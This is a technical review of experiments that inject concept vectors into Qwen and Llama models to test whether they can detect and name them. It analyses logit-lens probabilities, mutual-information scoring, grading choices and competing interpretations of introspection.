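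Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reduce the problem by prefilling "The answer is". *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) recommends the same approach because the model may otherwise start with words that aren't an answer, or use an answer token for a purely grammatical purpose. Laubrock excludes conditions in which the two possible answers together have less than 30% of the probability. That check would catch cases where "yes" gained on "no" only because both had become very unlikely.

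Prefilling doesn't make an answer stable. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) simulated 32 million survey answers and measured how well they agreed when the response options were reordered or relabelled. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models with 32 to 70 billion parameters scored 0.27 with plain first-token probabilities and 0.32 after the prefix "My answer is". They scored 0.76 when they gave open-ended answers and the same model then classified them. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust, except in a model whose first token usually matched its text. A logit reading can therefore be precise under one prompt and still change under another.

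The few direct tests of temperature give no general rule. Wang and colleagues found that a higher temperature made written answers less consistent but brought them closer to the first-token choice, partly because the models refused less often. Ahnert and colleagues saw no clear pattern when they compared greedy decoding with the models' default temperatures. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that models matched human answers most closely when they reasoned in text and sampled their replies, but that comparison changes the prompt as well as the decoding.

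The closest evidence from concept injection is about where in a reply the answer appears. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* had a grader read 2,915 coherent replies from Qwen3-235B word by word. In a substantial share of them, the first token settled whether the model claimed to detect an injection. P(yes) at the first position should predict the written answer well in those replies, but in the rest the answer depends on what the model writes next.

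### From a reply to a published rate

The detection rate also depends on how researchers treat incoherent replies. The replication calculates its rates over coherent replies only, including those in which the model denies being able to introspect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* counts an incoherent reply as "no". If 100 injections produced 30 claims of detection, 30 denials and 40 incoherent replies, the first method would give a rate of 50% and the second a rate of 30%.

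Both choices are acceptable, but the two rates measure different things. The first is the rate among coherent replies, and these may come mostly from concepts that disturbed the model less. The replication keeps strengths at which as few as 5% of replies are coherent at some layers, so with 821 concepts per setting, a rate could rest on about 41 replies. The second rate counts a reply as a failure whether the model failed to detect the concept or failed to write coherently.

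Another model then grades the text. The replication uses Claude 3 Haiku, and the *Mechanisms* experiments use GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini follows the same order rule as Lindsey's grader, and that rule cannot be applied from the first token alone.

Small grading errors matter most when real detections are rare. If a grader wrongly marked 1% of denials as claims, the rates in the test case would rise from 0.2% and 0.3% to about 1.2% and 1.3%. Telling them apart would then take nearly 200,000 samples per condition instead of 39,000. Parikh avoids this by matching the first word exactly. Similarly, the replication counts mentions of the injected concept by searching the replies for the word, because the grader was sometimes too permissive.

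## Choosing the injected concept from a numbered list

P(yes) can show that Qwen responds to an injection, but not whether its response depends on which concept was injected. For the vgel.me post, Vogel first tested this by letting the model name the concept. Vogel prefilled the reply up to "the injected thought seems to be", added an opening quotation mark, and used the logit lens to track the model's next-word predictions across the layers. After an injection of "cat", the probability of "cat" peaked at about 0.5%. The injection mostly raised the probability of words from the prompt, such as "inject", "concept" and "thought". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore gave Qwen a multiple-choice question.

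### Ten options, ten digits

The injection works as in the yes/no experiment. The question is now "Which concept, if any, did I inject?", followed by ten numbered options: cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming, music and "no injection". Qwen is instructed to answer with the number.

At each layer, the logit lens gives a score for each of the ten digits, and a softmax over these scores turns them into probabilities. Qwen might give a certain digit a higher probability whatever concept it stands for, so Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ask each question five times with the options in a new order, match the digits back to their concepts, and average each concept's probabilities.

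Four steps lead from these probabilities to a number of bits:

1. The averaged probabilities for each injected concept form one row of a confusion matrix.
2. The researchers delete the "no injection" column.
3. They divide each row by its sum, so that the nine remaining probabilities add up to 100% again.
4. They compute I = H(pred) − H(pred | actual), counting all nine injections as equally frequent.

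H(pred) is the entropy of the average row, which measures how varied the answers are overall. H(pred | actual) is the average entropy of the individual rows, which measures how varied the answers are when the injected concept stays the same. The difference is the variation associated with the injected concept. A model that always chose "programming" would have zero for both terms, and a model that guessed uniformly at random would have 3.17 bits for both, so each would score 0.

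With the correct description of the injection and no document, Qwen scored 0.61 bits at layer 62 (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues give 0.62 in the ICML abstract). The introspection document raised this to 1.05 bits. Of the 24 prompts, the poetic question with the document on human introspection produced the highest score, 1.66 bits, or 52% of the maximum of 3.17. The lowest score was 0.52 bits.

### Which concepts Qwen identifies

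The table breaks down the 1.05-bit result. The last column is the first column divided by the product of nine and the second column. It gives the probability that an answer is right if you know only the answer and that all nine injections are equally common. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

| Concept | Probability of this answer when it is the injected concept | Average probability of this answer over all nine injections | Chance that this answer is right |
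|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 89% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% | 73% |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% | 38% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 33% |
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 26% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% | 23% |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% | 21% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 11% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 6% |

"Programming" and "truth" together receive 75% of the probability. Qwen almost always chooses "programming" after an injection of programming, but it also chooses it after many other injections, so that answer is right only about one time in four. Qwen misses most injections of love, but it is nearly always right when it answers "love". An early version of the paper attributed the frequent choice of "programming" partly to a bias in the model itself, which is plausible for a model built to write code.

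Qwen fails completely on cats and bread, although "cat" had raised P(yes) to 53.1% in Vogel's first experiments. A concept that is easy to detect can apparently still be hard to pick from a list. The result also depends on the prompt. With the poetic question and poetic text, Qwen scored 1.36 bits and chose correctly for 92% of programming injections, 75% of death injections and 71% of truth injections. This change of wording moved death from one of the worst concepts to one of the best.

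The averages in the table also limit the score to their entropy, which is 2.06 bits. A model whose answers were this lopsided could not reach 3.17 bits, however consistent it was. Qwen's score of 1.05 bits is about half of the 2.06-bit limit.

### How 30% correct can carry 1.05 bits

The first column averages 29.7%. For N options and an accuracy of p, a common formula converts accuracy to bits:

bits = log₂ N + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p) / (N − 1)]

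With nine options and 29.7% accuracy, the formula gives 0.18 bits, about a sixth of the published figure. It assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, which isn't true for Qwen.

Research on brain-computer interfaces, which let paralysed people choose letters with their brain signals, has faced the same problem. *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* (Thompson, Blain-Moraes and Huggins, 2013) reviewed 72 articles and found 12 different combinations of performance measures. More than half of the articles reported only accuracy, which depends on the number of options and doesn't show differences between them. In one common design, the rows and columns of a letter grid flash in turn, and the system tends to pick a neighbour of the intended row or column. *Prediction of Auditory and Visual P300 Brain-Computer Interface Aptitude*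 therefore rejects the formula for such grids and uses mutual information instead.

The next table compares Qwen with some invented models, all of them tested on the same nine concepts.

| Answers | Correct | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always "programming" | 11% | 0 |
| Errors spread evenly over the other eight concepts | 30% | 0.18 |
| "Programming" after programming, "truth" after everything else | 22% | 0.50 |
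| "Programming" after programming and four other concepts, "truth" after the remaining four | 22% | 0.99 |
| All correct, except that love and fear are always swapped | 78% | 3.17 |
| Qwen, correct description and introspection document | 30% | 1.05 |

Telling one concept apart from the other eight is enough to score 0.50 bits, so the weakest of the 24 prompts, at 0.52 bits, may show little more than that. A model that only sorted the nine concepts into two groups would come close to Qwen's 1.05 bits.

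Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno (2014), in *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful*, found that some confusion matrices with high accuracy carry almost no information. They also reanalysed a competition in which programs used magnetic recordings of the brain to identify which of five video clips a person was watching. The winner was right 68.0% of the time and the fourth-placed program 62.2%. But the published figures work out at 0.95 bits for the winner and 1.03 bits for the fourth-placed program, which was better at distinguishing short clips from long ones.

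They count it as an advantage that mutual information stays the same when the names of the answers are swapped, because it can then reveal a classifier that has learned the right groups under the wrong names. The same property is a drawback for the claim that Qwen identifies the concept.

The mutual information score rules out generic noise only if that noise affects the answer in the same way for every concept. But the nine vectors may well disturb Qwen to different degrees. If Qwen tended to answer "programming" when strongly disturbed and "truth" when weakly disturbed, the score could approach 1 bit without Qwen recognizing the content of any concept.

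Only the correct answers can be evidence against this, and some are stronger evidence than others. If Qwen had assigned each concept at random to one of its two favourite answers, programming and truth, it would have matched both of those concepts correctly a quarter of the time. The correct answers for love and fear are stronger evidence, because Qwen rarely gives these answers and does so mainly after the matching injection. A stricter test would calculate the accuracy for all 362,880 ways of pairing the nine rows with the nine names. The average over these pairings is exactly one ninth, or 11.1%, and the share that reach Qwen's 29.7% would show how easily chance could produce its result.

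### Who could use the information

The figures of 0.18 and 1.05 bits both have a precise meaning in the theory of usable information by Xu and colleagues. They describe a reader by a family V of prediction rules. Each rule f takes the evidence Y, here Qwen's answer, and gives a probability to every possible value of X, here the concept. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any rule in the family can reach:

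H_V(X | Y) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[Y](X)

Usable information is the reduction in this penalty from seeing Y:

I_V(Y → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X | Y)

where H_V(X) is the lowest penalty without Y. The family must always allow the reader to ignore Y, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, the definition gives ordinary mutual information. If it contains only straight-line predictions with a fixed amount of noise, it gives a multiple of R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

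A reader who knows how often Qwen is right, but not how it errs, can at best assign 29.7% to the concept Qwen chose and 8.8% to each of the others, which gains 0.18 bits over guessing. A reader who has the full confusion matrix gains 1.05 bits. After the answer "programming", for example, this reader can almost rule out "truth". The answers contain the extra 0.87 bits, but only someone who has seen how Qwen answers after known injections can use them, and an ordinary user hasn't.

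Learning the matrix takes data. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error of an estimate from N examples. The limit typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and is larger for more flexible families. The first reader has to learn one number and the second 72, eight for each of the nine rows. Thompson and colleagues point out that this soon becomes impractical with more options. A grid of 36 letters has a matrix of 1,296 cells, but studies of such grids used an average of 30 selections.

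### The deleted "no injection" option

Deleting the "no injection" column changes the result a great deal. An earlier version of the paper has a table for the same prompt and layer in which the average probabilities of the nine concepts add up to 52.5%. The other 47.5% must belong to "no injection", so the table evidently shows the figures from before the deletion. Comparing the two versions shows how much probability "no injection" had in each row.

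| Injected concept | Probability of "no injection" | Probability of the right concept | The same after the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 97% | 3.07% | 95.6% |
| Death | 99% | 0.05% | 5.9% |
| Fear | 73% | 2.70% | 10.2% |
| Love | 33% | 25.93% | 38.9% |
| Programming | 1% | 98.74% | 99.7% |

When the concept "truth" was injected, Qwen gave almost all of its probability to the "no injection" option. The nine concepts shared about 3%, nearly all of it on "truth", and dividing by the row sum raised the figure for "truth" to 95.6%. The earlier version listed "truth" among the concepts with a weak or absent signal, while the latest one says that Qwen almost always identifies it. With the "no injection" option included, the right answer had an average probability of 16.2% across all nine concepts, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten options.

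The "no injection" column is deleted because Qwen tends not to report injections at all, which could hide a real preference among the concepts, just as a high threshold hides a shift in P(yes). Keeping the column would also mix detection into the measure. Qwen detects some injections more often than others, so the share of "no injection" varies from 1% to 99% between concepts, and an observer could gain about 0.60 bits about the concept from that share alone.

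But a preference within the remaining 3% may have nothing to do with the injection. If Qwen detects no injection, its second choice could be the same every time. That choice may be "truth", which gets a third of the probability over all injections and which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues name as one of the two usual wrong answers after injections of cats, bread and death. If "truth" also leads in the row for a run without an injection, once "no injection" is excluded, its 95.6% is a coincidence.

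### Why the score depends on the layer

All the scores for the 32B model come from layer 62 of 64, not from the output. vgel and colleagues say they chose this layer because it gave the best result. With most prompts, mutual information peaks at layers 60 to 62 and drops sharply in the last two layers. The two larger models show the same pattern, with peaks at layer 78 of 80, so the peak is unlikely to be a product of searching through layers. But the digit Qwen would write comes from the final layer, after the drop.

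The matrix holds the probabilities of single digits, so the curve shows the information in one digit drawn at random from the probabilities at each layer. That depends on how concentrated the probabilities are, so it doesn't measure how much information the layer contains. Suppose there were only two concepts, and the right one always led by 2 logits. A drawn digit would be right 88% of the time and carry 0.47 bits. If later layers halved the lead to 1 logit, a drawn digit would be right 73% of the time and carry 0.16 bits, even though the top-ranked digit would still be right in every trial.

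The drop in the last two layers could therefore mean that the probabilities flatten, that the model loses information about the concept, or that this information changes to a form the digits no longer express. Counting how often the right digit ranks first at each layer would distinguish flattening from the other two possibilities.

The rise before layer 62 is also ambiguous. The injection ends at layer 42, but attention in later layers can still bring information from the altered cache to the last token. Or the information may already be at the last token in a highly nonlinear form, which can make it unusable to a simple reader, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out. The logit lens is, in the terms of Xu and colleagues, a reader with a single fixed rule.

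### Counting sampled answers instead of reading probabilities

A researcher without access to the logits would have to fill the confusion matrix with counts of the digits the model writes. Mutual information estimated from counts is too high on average. *Temporal coding of echo spectral shape in the bat auditory cortex* explains why with the example of a neuron that fires at random, with the same probabilities for every sound. In a small number of trials, it will happen to fire more often after some sounds than after others, so it will seem to distinguish them.

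For a table of R rows and C columns, the excess is approximately

bias ≈ (R − 1)(C − 1) / (2N ln 2)

where N is the total number of answers. With nine rows and nine columns, this comes to 64 / 1.386N, or about 46/N bits. Ninety answers, ten for each concept, would add 0.5 bits. The approximation is poor for so few answers, and an exact calculation for a model that guesses evenly among nine concepts gives 0.62 bits. Pure guessing would thus match the 0.61 bits that Qwen scored without a document. With 900 answers the bias falls to about 0.05 bits, and with 4,600 to 0.01.

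The simplest correction is to subtract the formula's value. The formula assumes that all cells of the table are in use, so it overestimates the bias for a model that only ever gives two or three different answers. Researchers can instead count only the cells that occur, as *Bias in O-Information Estimation* does for a related three-variable measure. In its simulations, this correction worked well for some combinations of sample size and number of categories and failed for others.

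The other common method is to shuffle the labels. The researcher keeps the model's answers, reassigns the injected concepts at random, and computes the mutual information again. Shuffling removes any real connection between concepts and answers, so the mutual information that remains is bias. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* averages the results of 500 shuffles and subtracts that average from the original estimate. The corrected estimate approaches the true value as the amount of data grows without limit. With limited data, according to *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, the method subtracts slightly too much when the true information is high. It is more accurate when the true information is low, which is also when the correction matters most.

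Shuffles can also be used to test significance. In *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms*, a cell counts as informative only if its real score is higher than all 100 shuffled scores. In a single comparison, a cell with no information would have about a 1 in 101 chance of passing.

The closest parallel to the concept list is *Morphological Neural Computation Restores Discrimination of Naturalistic Textures in Trans-radial Amputees*, where people with an amputated arm had to tell six textures apart. The researchers computed mutual information from the six-by-six confusion matrix, applied a correction for limited data, and then subtracted the average of 200 bootstrap repetitions. Combining two methods in this way subtracts the same bias twice unless the first correction is also applied to the repetitions.

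Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read probabilities, so random draws add nothing to their scores, but the random order of the list still could. For example, if a model always answered "3" and each injected concept had its own five random orders, "3" would stand for a different mix of concepts in each row, and the matrix would show about 1.1 bits of mutual information. Pooling 50 orders per concept would reduce this to about 0.1 bits. This effect can't explain the main pattern in Qwen, because a preference for one digit could not put 99.7% of the probability on "programming" across shuffled lists. It could add a little to the weaker rows, and using the same set of orders for every concept would remove it.

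Publishing the whole confusion matrix is safer than reporting a single number, which can mislead in many ways. *Analyzing an organism's sensors using Maximum Entropy (MaxEnt) models* recommends this for living senses because the matrix contains more information than one figure in bits and may be slightly easier to estimate. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues print the matrices for all their prompts as images.

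### The choice of prompts and concepts

When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues extended the grid from 16 prompts to 24, the highest score rose from 1.36 to 1.66 bits. The results hardly varied between random seeds. But a maximum over prompts can rise but never fall as researchers try more of them, and the best prompt for these nine concepts may not be the best for nine others. The full range, from 0.52 to 1.66 bits, therefore describes Qwen better than the maximum alone.

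The score may also depend on the choice of the nine concepts, which were selected partly by how well Qwen detected them. vgel and colleagues tried to find a better set for identification by choosing words that lie far apart in an embedding, a numerical map of meanings, but that set did worse. They call their scores lower bounds on what could be achieved. This is fair for the best possible list, but the scores don't show how well an average list would do, and a list of near-synonyms would probably score much lower.

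The two larger models did worse at identification. Qwen2.5-72B reached at most 1.19 bits, with the correct description and filler text, and Llama-3.3-70B at most 0.92, with the vague question and the positive document on another topic. Llama scored below 0.6 bits with most prompts. The researchers injected concepts at a different strength in each model, so the scores don't cleanly compare the models' ability. Still, detection and identification need not improve together, because Qwen2.5-72B was by far the best of the three at answering "yes" and "no" correctly.

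### Do detection and identification go together?

In the 32B model, prompts that raised P(yes) on injected trials also tended to raise the number of bits. The correlation over the original 16 prompts was 0.68 (p = 0.004), so one measure accounts for about 46% of the variation in the other. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take this as a sign that both tasks draw on the same capacity.

The ordinary p-value assumes the 16 prompts are independent, though many share a question or a document. The latest version of the paper therefore uses a permutation test that preserves this structure by reordering the four questions and six documents in all 17,280 possible ways. The correlation is much weaker in the larger models, at 0.23 for Llama (p = 0.32) and 0.19 for Qwen2.5-72B (p = 0.48), so any shared capacity may be specific to the smaller Qwen.

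Even there, the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It uses P(yes) on injected trials without subtracting false positives, so a prompt that makes Qwen say "yes" to everything counts as highly sensitive. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues note that the number of bits is highest where detection is at chance. Prompt length could also contribute to the correlation, because injecting over more tokens might strengthen both effects even if separate mechanisms produce them. Comparing only prompts of equal length, and using the yes/no logit difference between injected and normal runs, would better test whether Qwen's "yes" and its choice of concept have a common source.

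## Naming the concept freely in two large open models

With a numbered list, the model can choose from the possible concepts. Without one, a model that detects an injected thought has to come up with the right word itself. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested the case without a list on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, which has also appeared as *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*.

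They used Lindsey's prompt and 50 concepts, plus 771 common English nouns. As in Lindsey's test, the vector stayed active while the model wrote. For Qwen alone, they tested all 821 concepts at every combination of 15 layers and five strengths, which made 61,575 injection trials.

At the best layers, Qwen reported detecting an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model did so on the control trials. Qwen named the concept correctly at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama 12.9%. A random guess among 821 words would be right about 0.1% of the time, so the injection clearly affects which word the models give. Lederman and Mahowald argue that it does so indirectly. The models, they suggest, detect that something happened without having access to what it was, and the injection then makes the right word more likely. They call this detection content-agnostic.

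The term allows for some concepts being easier to detect than others. Qwen did best on words such as "effect", "statement" and "program", and Llama on "personality", "forest" and "genius". Lederman and Mahowald multiply each raw vector by the strength, so a concept with a longer vector gets a larger injection. A detection signal that carried no information about the concept could therefore still occur more often for some concepts than for others.

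### Apples

Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of these guesses (74.8%) were "apple". "Dog" came second with 6.0%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Neither "apple" nor "dog" was among the 821 injected concepts.

Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a standard example of a word. Without an injection, it gives "apple" a probability of 97% when told to "Name a word", but only 2.4% when told to "Pick a random word". With the injection prompt but no injection, the logit lens shows at most 0.014% for "apple" at any layer. Llama gives "apple" only 0.01% after "Name a word" and still tends to name it when steered. The steering itself may therefore favour the word. When asked "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", Qwen answered "no" when unsteered but "yes" in 22.7% of steered trials.

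The other wrong guesses also look like defaults. Excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete than the injected words (4.06 against 3.70 on a standard concreteness scale) and more pleasant (6.59 against 5.79 on a pleasantness scale). Llama's guesses differed in the same directions. Lederman and Mahowald reason that a model with some access to the content would make errors related to the injected concept.

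Their grading weakens this argument. They instructed the grader to be very lenient and to accept "weather" for "lightning" or "cold" for "snow". Only a clearly unrelated word counted as wrong, so the wrong guesses are unrelated to the injected concept largely by definition. The low rate of correct naming is better evidence, because it stays below 14% even with near misses counted as correct. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses are the same word, so an observer can learn little about the concept from them. The smaller Qwen's wrong choices from the numbered list were more informative because they followed a pattern.

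### Priming the model with the concept word

A steered model could report that it detects an injected concept without any access to its internal state. If steering makes the model expect text about blood, it may treat a prompt that never mentions blood as unusual and infer that someone has interfered. Lederman and Mahowald call this probability matching and compare it to a person who infers that they are drunk because the room is spinning.

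To test a version of this idea, the researchers replaced the model's prefilled "Ok." with the injected concept, such as "Blood." This reply is strange for an unsteered model but less strange for one steered towards blood. If models reported injections because the conversation looked odd, unsteered models should start to report them too, but they never did. When the researchers presented the same exchange as a conversation with another model, unsteered models did report an injection in that model.

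In steered models, priming led to more correct names but not more detections. Naming improved because the answer was now in the conversation and the model could repeat it.

### Removing the vector before the reply

In a third experiment, Lederman and Mahowald injected the concept into Qwen only while it processed the prompt, and compared this with steering that continued through the reply. With prompt-only steering, the vector can affect the reply only through the KV cache, as in the protocol of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues.

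Detection rates changed little. At four of the layers the two conditions did not differ significantly, and at most of the others continuous steering gave slightly higher rates. At layer 80 prompt-only steering gave the higher rate, 3.6% compared with 2.4%. Mentions of the injected concept, however, fell sharply for injections at layers 50 to 90. There was no significant difference at layers 20 to 40, but correct names were already rare there, so their rate could not fall much.

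Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model does not settle on a concept when it detects the injection, and that continued steering later causes it to name the injected concept. This is the "concept leakage" that *Introspection or entropy?* proposed for open models.

Removing the vector also weakens the signal, so another possible reading is that naming needs a stronger signal than detection. The model has to separate two cases to answer "yes" or "no", but thousands to name the concept. A single weak signal that carries the content could therefore be enough for detection but not for producing the right word.

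### Correct names come later

The fourth experiment measured how far into the reply Qwen names a concept. The researchers used layers 20 to 35 and strengths 5 and 6, where Qwen reported injections in itself more often than in another model. "Apple" and other wrong names appeared after about 12 words. Correct names appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 for those at layer 35. A grader read the layer-35 replies word by word and found that claims of detection came first, then wrong names, then correct ones.

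Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model says "apple" early unless the steering is strong enough to prevent it. The delay fits this account, because each word written under active steering is another chance for the concept to appear. By the fortieth word, the model may also pick up hints from its own text, which would violate Lindsey's internality condition.

Timing alone can't rule out that the model has slow access to the content, though. Once the model answers "apple" at word 12, it is unlikely to look for another answer, so correct names will tend to come from replies where it answers later. This would be true whether the steering supplied the word or the model gradually worked out what had been injected.

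### Another model, hands and a cow

In three further controls, steered models answer questions about things they have no evidence for. If they still say "yes", their claims about themselves are less credible.

In the third-person control, the model reads a conversation between a researcher and another AI model, then says whether the other model had a thought injected. The researchers steer the model that reads the conversation. It sees only the reply "Ok." from the other model, so it has no good reason to report an injection. Unsteered models never reported one, but steered models often did. In Qwen, the rate rose steeply with injection at layers 65 to 75, and at the highest strengths Qwen reported injections in the other model more often than in itself. Qwen's claims to detect an injection at those layers are therefore poor evidence that it has noticed anything about its own state.

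Qwen named concepts best with injection at layer 70, and Llama with injection at layer 30. These are also the layers where each model made the most claims about the other model, so the most accurate names come from the settings where the claim of detection is least credible.

With injection at earlier layers, Qwen reported injections in itself far more often than in the other model. The gap reached 51 percentage points in Qwen (layer 25, strength 6) and 15 points in Llama (layer 40, strength 7). In the main text of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald take this gap as evidence that models have direct access to their internal states, but in an appendix they explain why they lost confidence in that interpretation. The third-person prompt was much longer than the first-person one. When they wrote an equally long prompt about a conversation with "yourself", reports of early-layer injections fell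 there too. When they used a short third-person prompt about a separate entity called "Chat", Qwen reported injections in the other model much more often than with the long prompt, though often still less than in itself. Some of the gap may be real, but much of it seems to come from prompt length.

The second control uses questions about impossible experiences. The researcher claims to be able to give the model the feeling of having hands, and to do so on half of the trials, then asks whether it has hands it can feel. Similar prompts cover mental images, touch and seeing the user's face. Steering made Qwen more likely to affirm such experiences, although it was less likely to affirm them than injected thoughts.

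The third control keeps the same framing but changes the question to "Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind?" Unsteered Qwen always answered "no". Steered Qwen answered "yes" in up to 12–16% of trials, with the peak at layer 30, while its detection rates for injected thoughts were 30–60%.

Lederman and Mahowald take the difference as support for real detection, but part of it may come from the two questions having different yes/no logit differences before the injection. If sampled rates are treated as probabilities, 14% corresponds to a logit difference of −1.8 and 45% to −0.2. The same general push toward "yes" would produce both rates if the question about the cow started 1.6 logits lower than the question about injected thoughts, and a gap of that size is plausible.

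The results on ordinary questions were less concerning. The researchers asked 20 of them while injecting the ten concepts each model detected best, for 15,000 trials per model. Questions that the unsteered model answered with "no" got a "yes" in less than 3% of trials, except for the question about fruits in Qwen and one about snakes' eyelids in Llama (11.2%). Steering also changed some other answers. Both unsteered models wrongly said that a household fire can destroy a diamond, but under steering Qwen said so in only 51.5% of trials and Llama in 30.1%. This would happen if steering made the models less certain, though the comparison relies on a single unsteered answer from each model.

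The controls therefore weaken the claim that the models detect the injection, but don't refute it. The injection makes the models more willing to accept strange claims, including claims about minds other than their own, but it doesn't make them say "yes" to everything.

### "Yes" inside, "no" in the reply

Lederman and Mahowald also applied the logit lens to trials in which the models denied that a concept had been injected. They used Lindsey's 50 concepts and computed P(yes)/P(no) at every layer after the injection. In the middle layers, the ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on trials without an injection, a shift of 2.3 to 6.9 logits. In the last layers, the ratio fell again, and the models answered "no".

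This matches what Vogel saw in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much smaller model than these two. The detection rates of 53.9% and 31.7% therefore leave out trials on which the injection affected how likely the model was to answer "yes". Some of these trials might have produced a "yes" under other sampling settings, because the settings used here can exclude an unlikely "yes".

The paper is inconsistent about the size of the effect, which an appendix gives as a factor of a million to a trillion. A ratio can also be misleading in the middle layers, where "yes" and "no" may both be so improbable that a large change in their ratio involves very little probability. Lederman and Mahowald, unlike Vogel, keep the vector active during the measurement, so it could affect the "yes" logit directly.

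A control makes it less likely that the injected vector simply promotes the word "yes". Such a vector should also have raised P(yes)/P(no) on ordinary questions with the answer "no", but the same type of injection left the ratio at or below its normal level at most layers. However, these questions are less strange than the one about injected thoughts, so the same measurement on the question about the cow would be a better comparison.

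### Why a list can succeed where free naming fails

A toy model shows how the same amount of evidence can lead to a correct choice from a list but a wrong answer in free text. Suppose an injection raises the logit of the right answer by a fixed amount and leaves all other logits unchanged. This multiplies the odds of the right answer by e to the power of that amount, or about 148 for an increase of 5. The inputs in the table are invented, and the other numbers follow exactly from them.

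| Probability of the right answer before the injection | After a boost of 2 logits | After a boost of 5 logits | After a boost of 10 logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (a rare word in free text) | 0.007% | 0.15% | 18% |
| 0.1% (a fairly likely word in free text) | 0.7% | 13% | 96% |
| 11.1% (one of nine equal options) | 48% | 95% | 99.96% |

A boost of 5 logits thus makes the listed option almost certain, while the rare word would appear about once in 670 draws. The rare word needs a boost of 11.5 logits for an even chance of being chosen, while the listed option needs only 2.1. A list can also exclude default answers such as "apple", so the injected concept doesn't have to compete with them.

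Under this account, the language model could have the same information about the concept in both tasks and still succeed with the list but fail at free naming. But the account assumes that the boost is the same in both tasks, which may be wrong. In free text, the injection has to promote the word itself. On a shuffled list, the language model has to connect the cached concept with the matching option and then promote that option's digit. This takes an extra step, but the list also provides a written word to compare with the injected pattern.

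Vogel's free-naming test on vgel.me, where "cat" never got above about 0.5%, seems at first to fit the toy model well. The prefilled reply already claimed a detection, so reluctance to claim one could not explain the failure. The vector did work, because when Vogel left it on and asked Qwen what it was thinking about, Qwen talked about cats. Free naming failed once the vector was removed, as it often did in Qwen3-235B.

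The words that gained most came from the prompt instead. With the long document, they included "Anthrop", the beginning of "Anthropic". Vogel suggests that the model may have had trouble distinguishing the injected concept from the text it was processing during the injection. That text discusses Anthropic's research, so the cached states contain "cat" mixed with many other topics. The injected concept would then compete with other plausible answers, which a list would exclude.

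However, the explanation doesn't fully account for "cat". If its probability before the injection had been 0.001%, reaching 0.5% would have taken a boost of 6.2 logits, and the same boost would give one of nine equal options a probability of 98%. But Qwen almost never chose "cats" from the list, even with the introspection document. Either the starting probability was higher and the boost smaller, or the boost didn't carry over to the digits. A proper comparison would need free naming of concepts that Qwen does pick from the list, such as "love" or "programming".

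The injected pattern might also persist in a form that Qwen can compare with other words but has no tendency to say. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the Jacobian lens, which could test this. The lens estimates how much an activation raises the chance of each word, now or later in the text, averaged over many contexts. If it found little sign of "cat" after the injection, the pattern would not be in a form that Qwen is ready to say. But the paper also finds that models use the same patterns for verbal reports and for flexible reasoning. Matching a concept to a digit on a shuffled list looks like flexible reasoning, so a pattern that isn't one of these would probably be hard to use on the list as well.

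### Does the model recognise what it can use?

Lederman and Mahowald accept that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B picks some injected concepts from a list better than chance, and they find it striking that the injection's effects persist. They deny that this shows introspection, because the effects may persist without the model recognising them as the result of an injection. Similarly, someone who has just read the word "bread" may be more likely to pick it from a list without knowing why.

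Pearson-Vogel and colleagues concede this and don't claim that Qwen monitors its own states. They defend a narrower position, which they call concept-specific intervention reporting. In their account, the injected pattern persists in the cache, and later processing uses it to answer the question. A content-free alarm could produce a "yes" but could not choose among nine concepts. They also concede that an alarm and a persisting concept, with no link between them, could together explain all their results.

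The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest, since both accept that the content of the injection can influence an answer. They disagree about whether using that content to answer a question about an injection is a kind of report. The free-naming results can't settle this, because they come from other models and mostly from trials with active steering. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found evidence that detecting and naming use largely separate circuits in Gemma 3 27B, which is compatible with both positions.

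Other models also differ in how far naming lags behind detection. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested whether models report injected pain states. Llama detected them in only one condition, and there it detected them more readily than it identified them. *Did I See It or Think It?* tested six models that accept images. On each trial, the model received an image, reported whether a thought had been injected, and named the thought in one word. With a plain grey image, Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61.3% of the injections but correctly named only 3.3% of the concepts. Gemma-3-27B reported 44.7% and named 31.3%, so when it reported an injection, it usually named the concept correctly.

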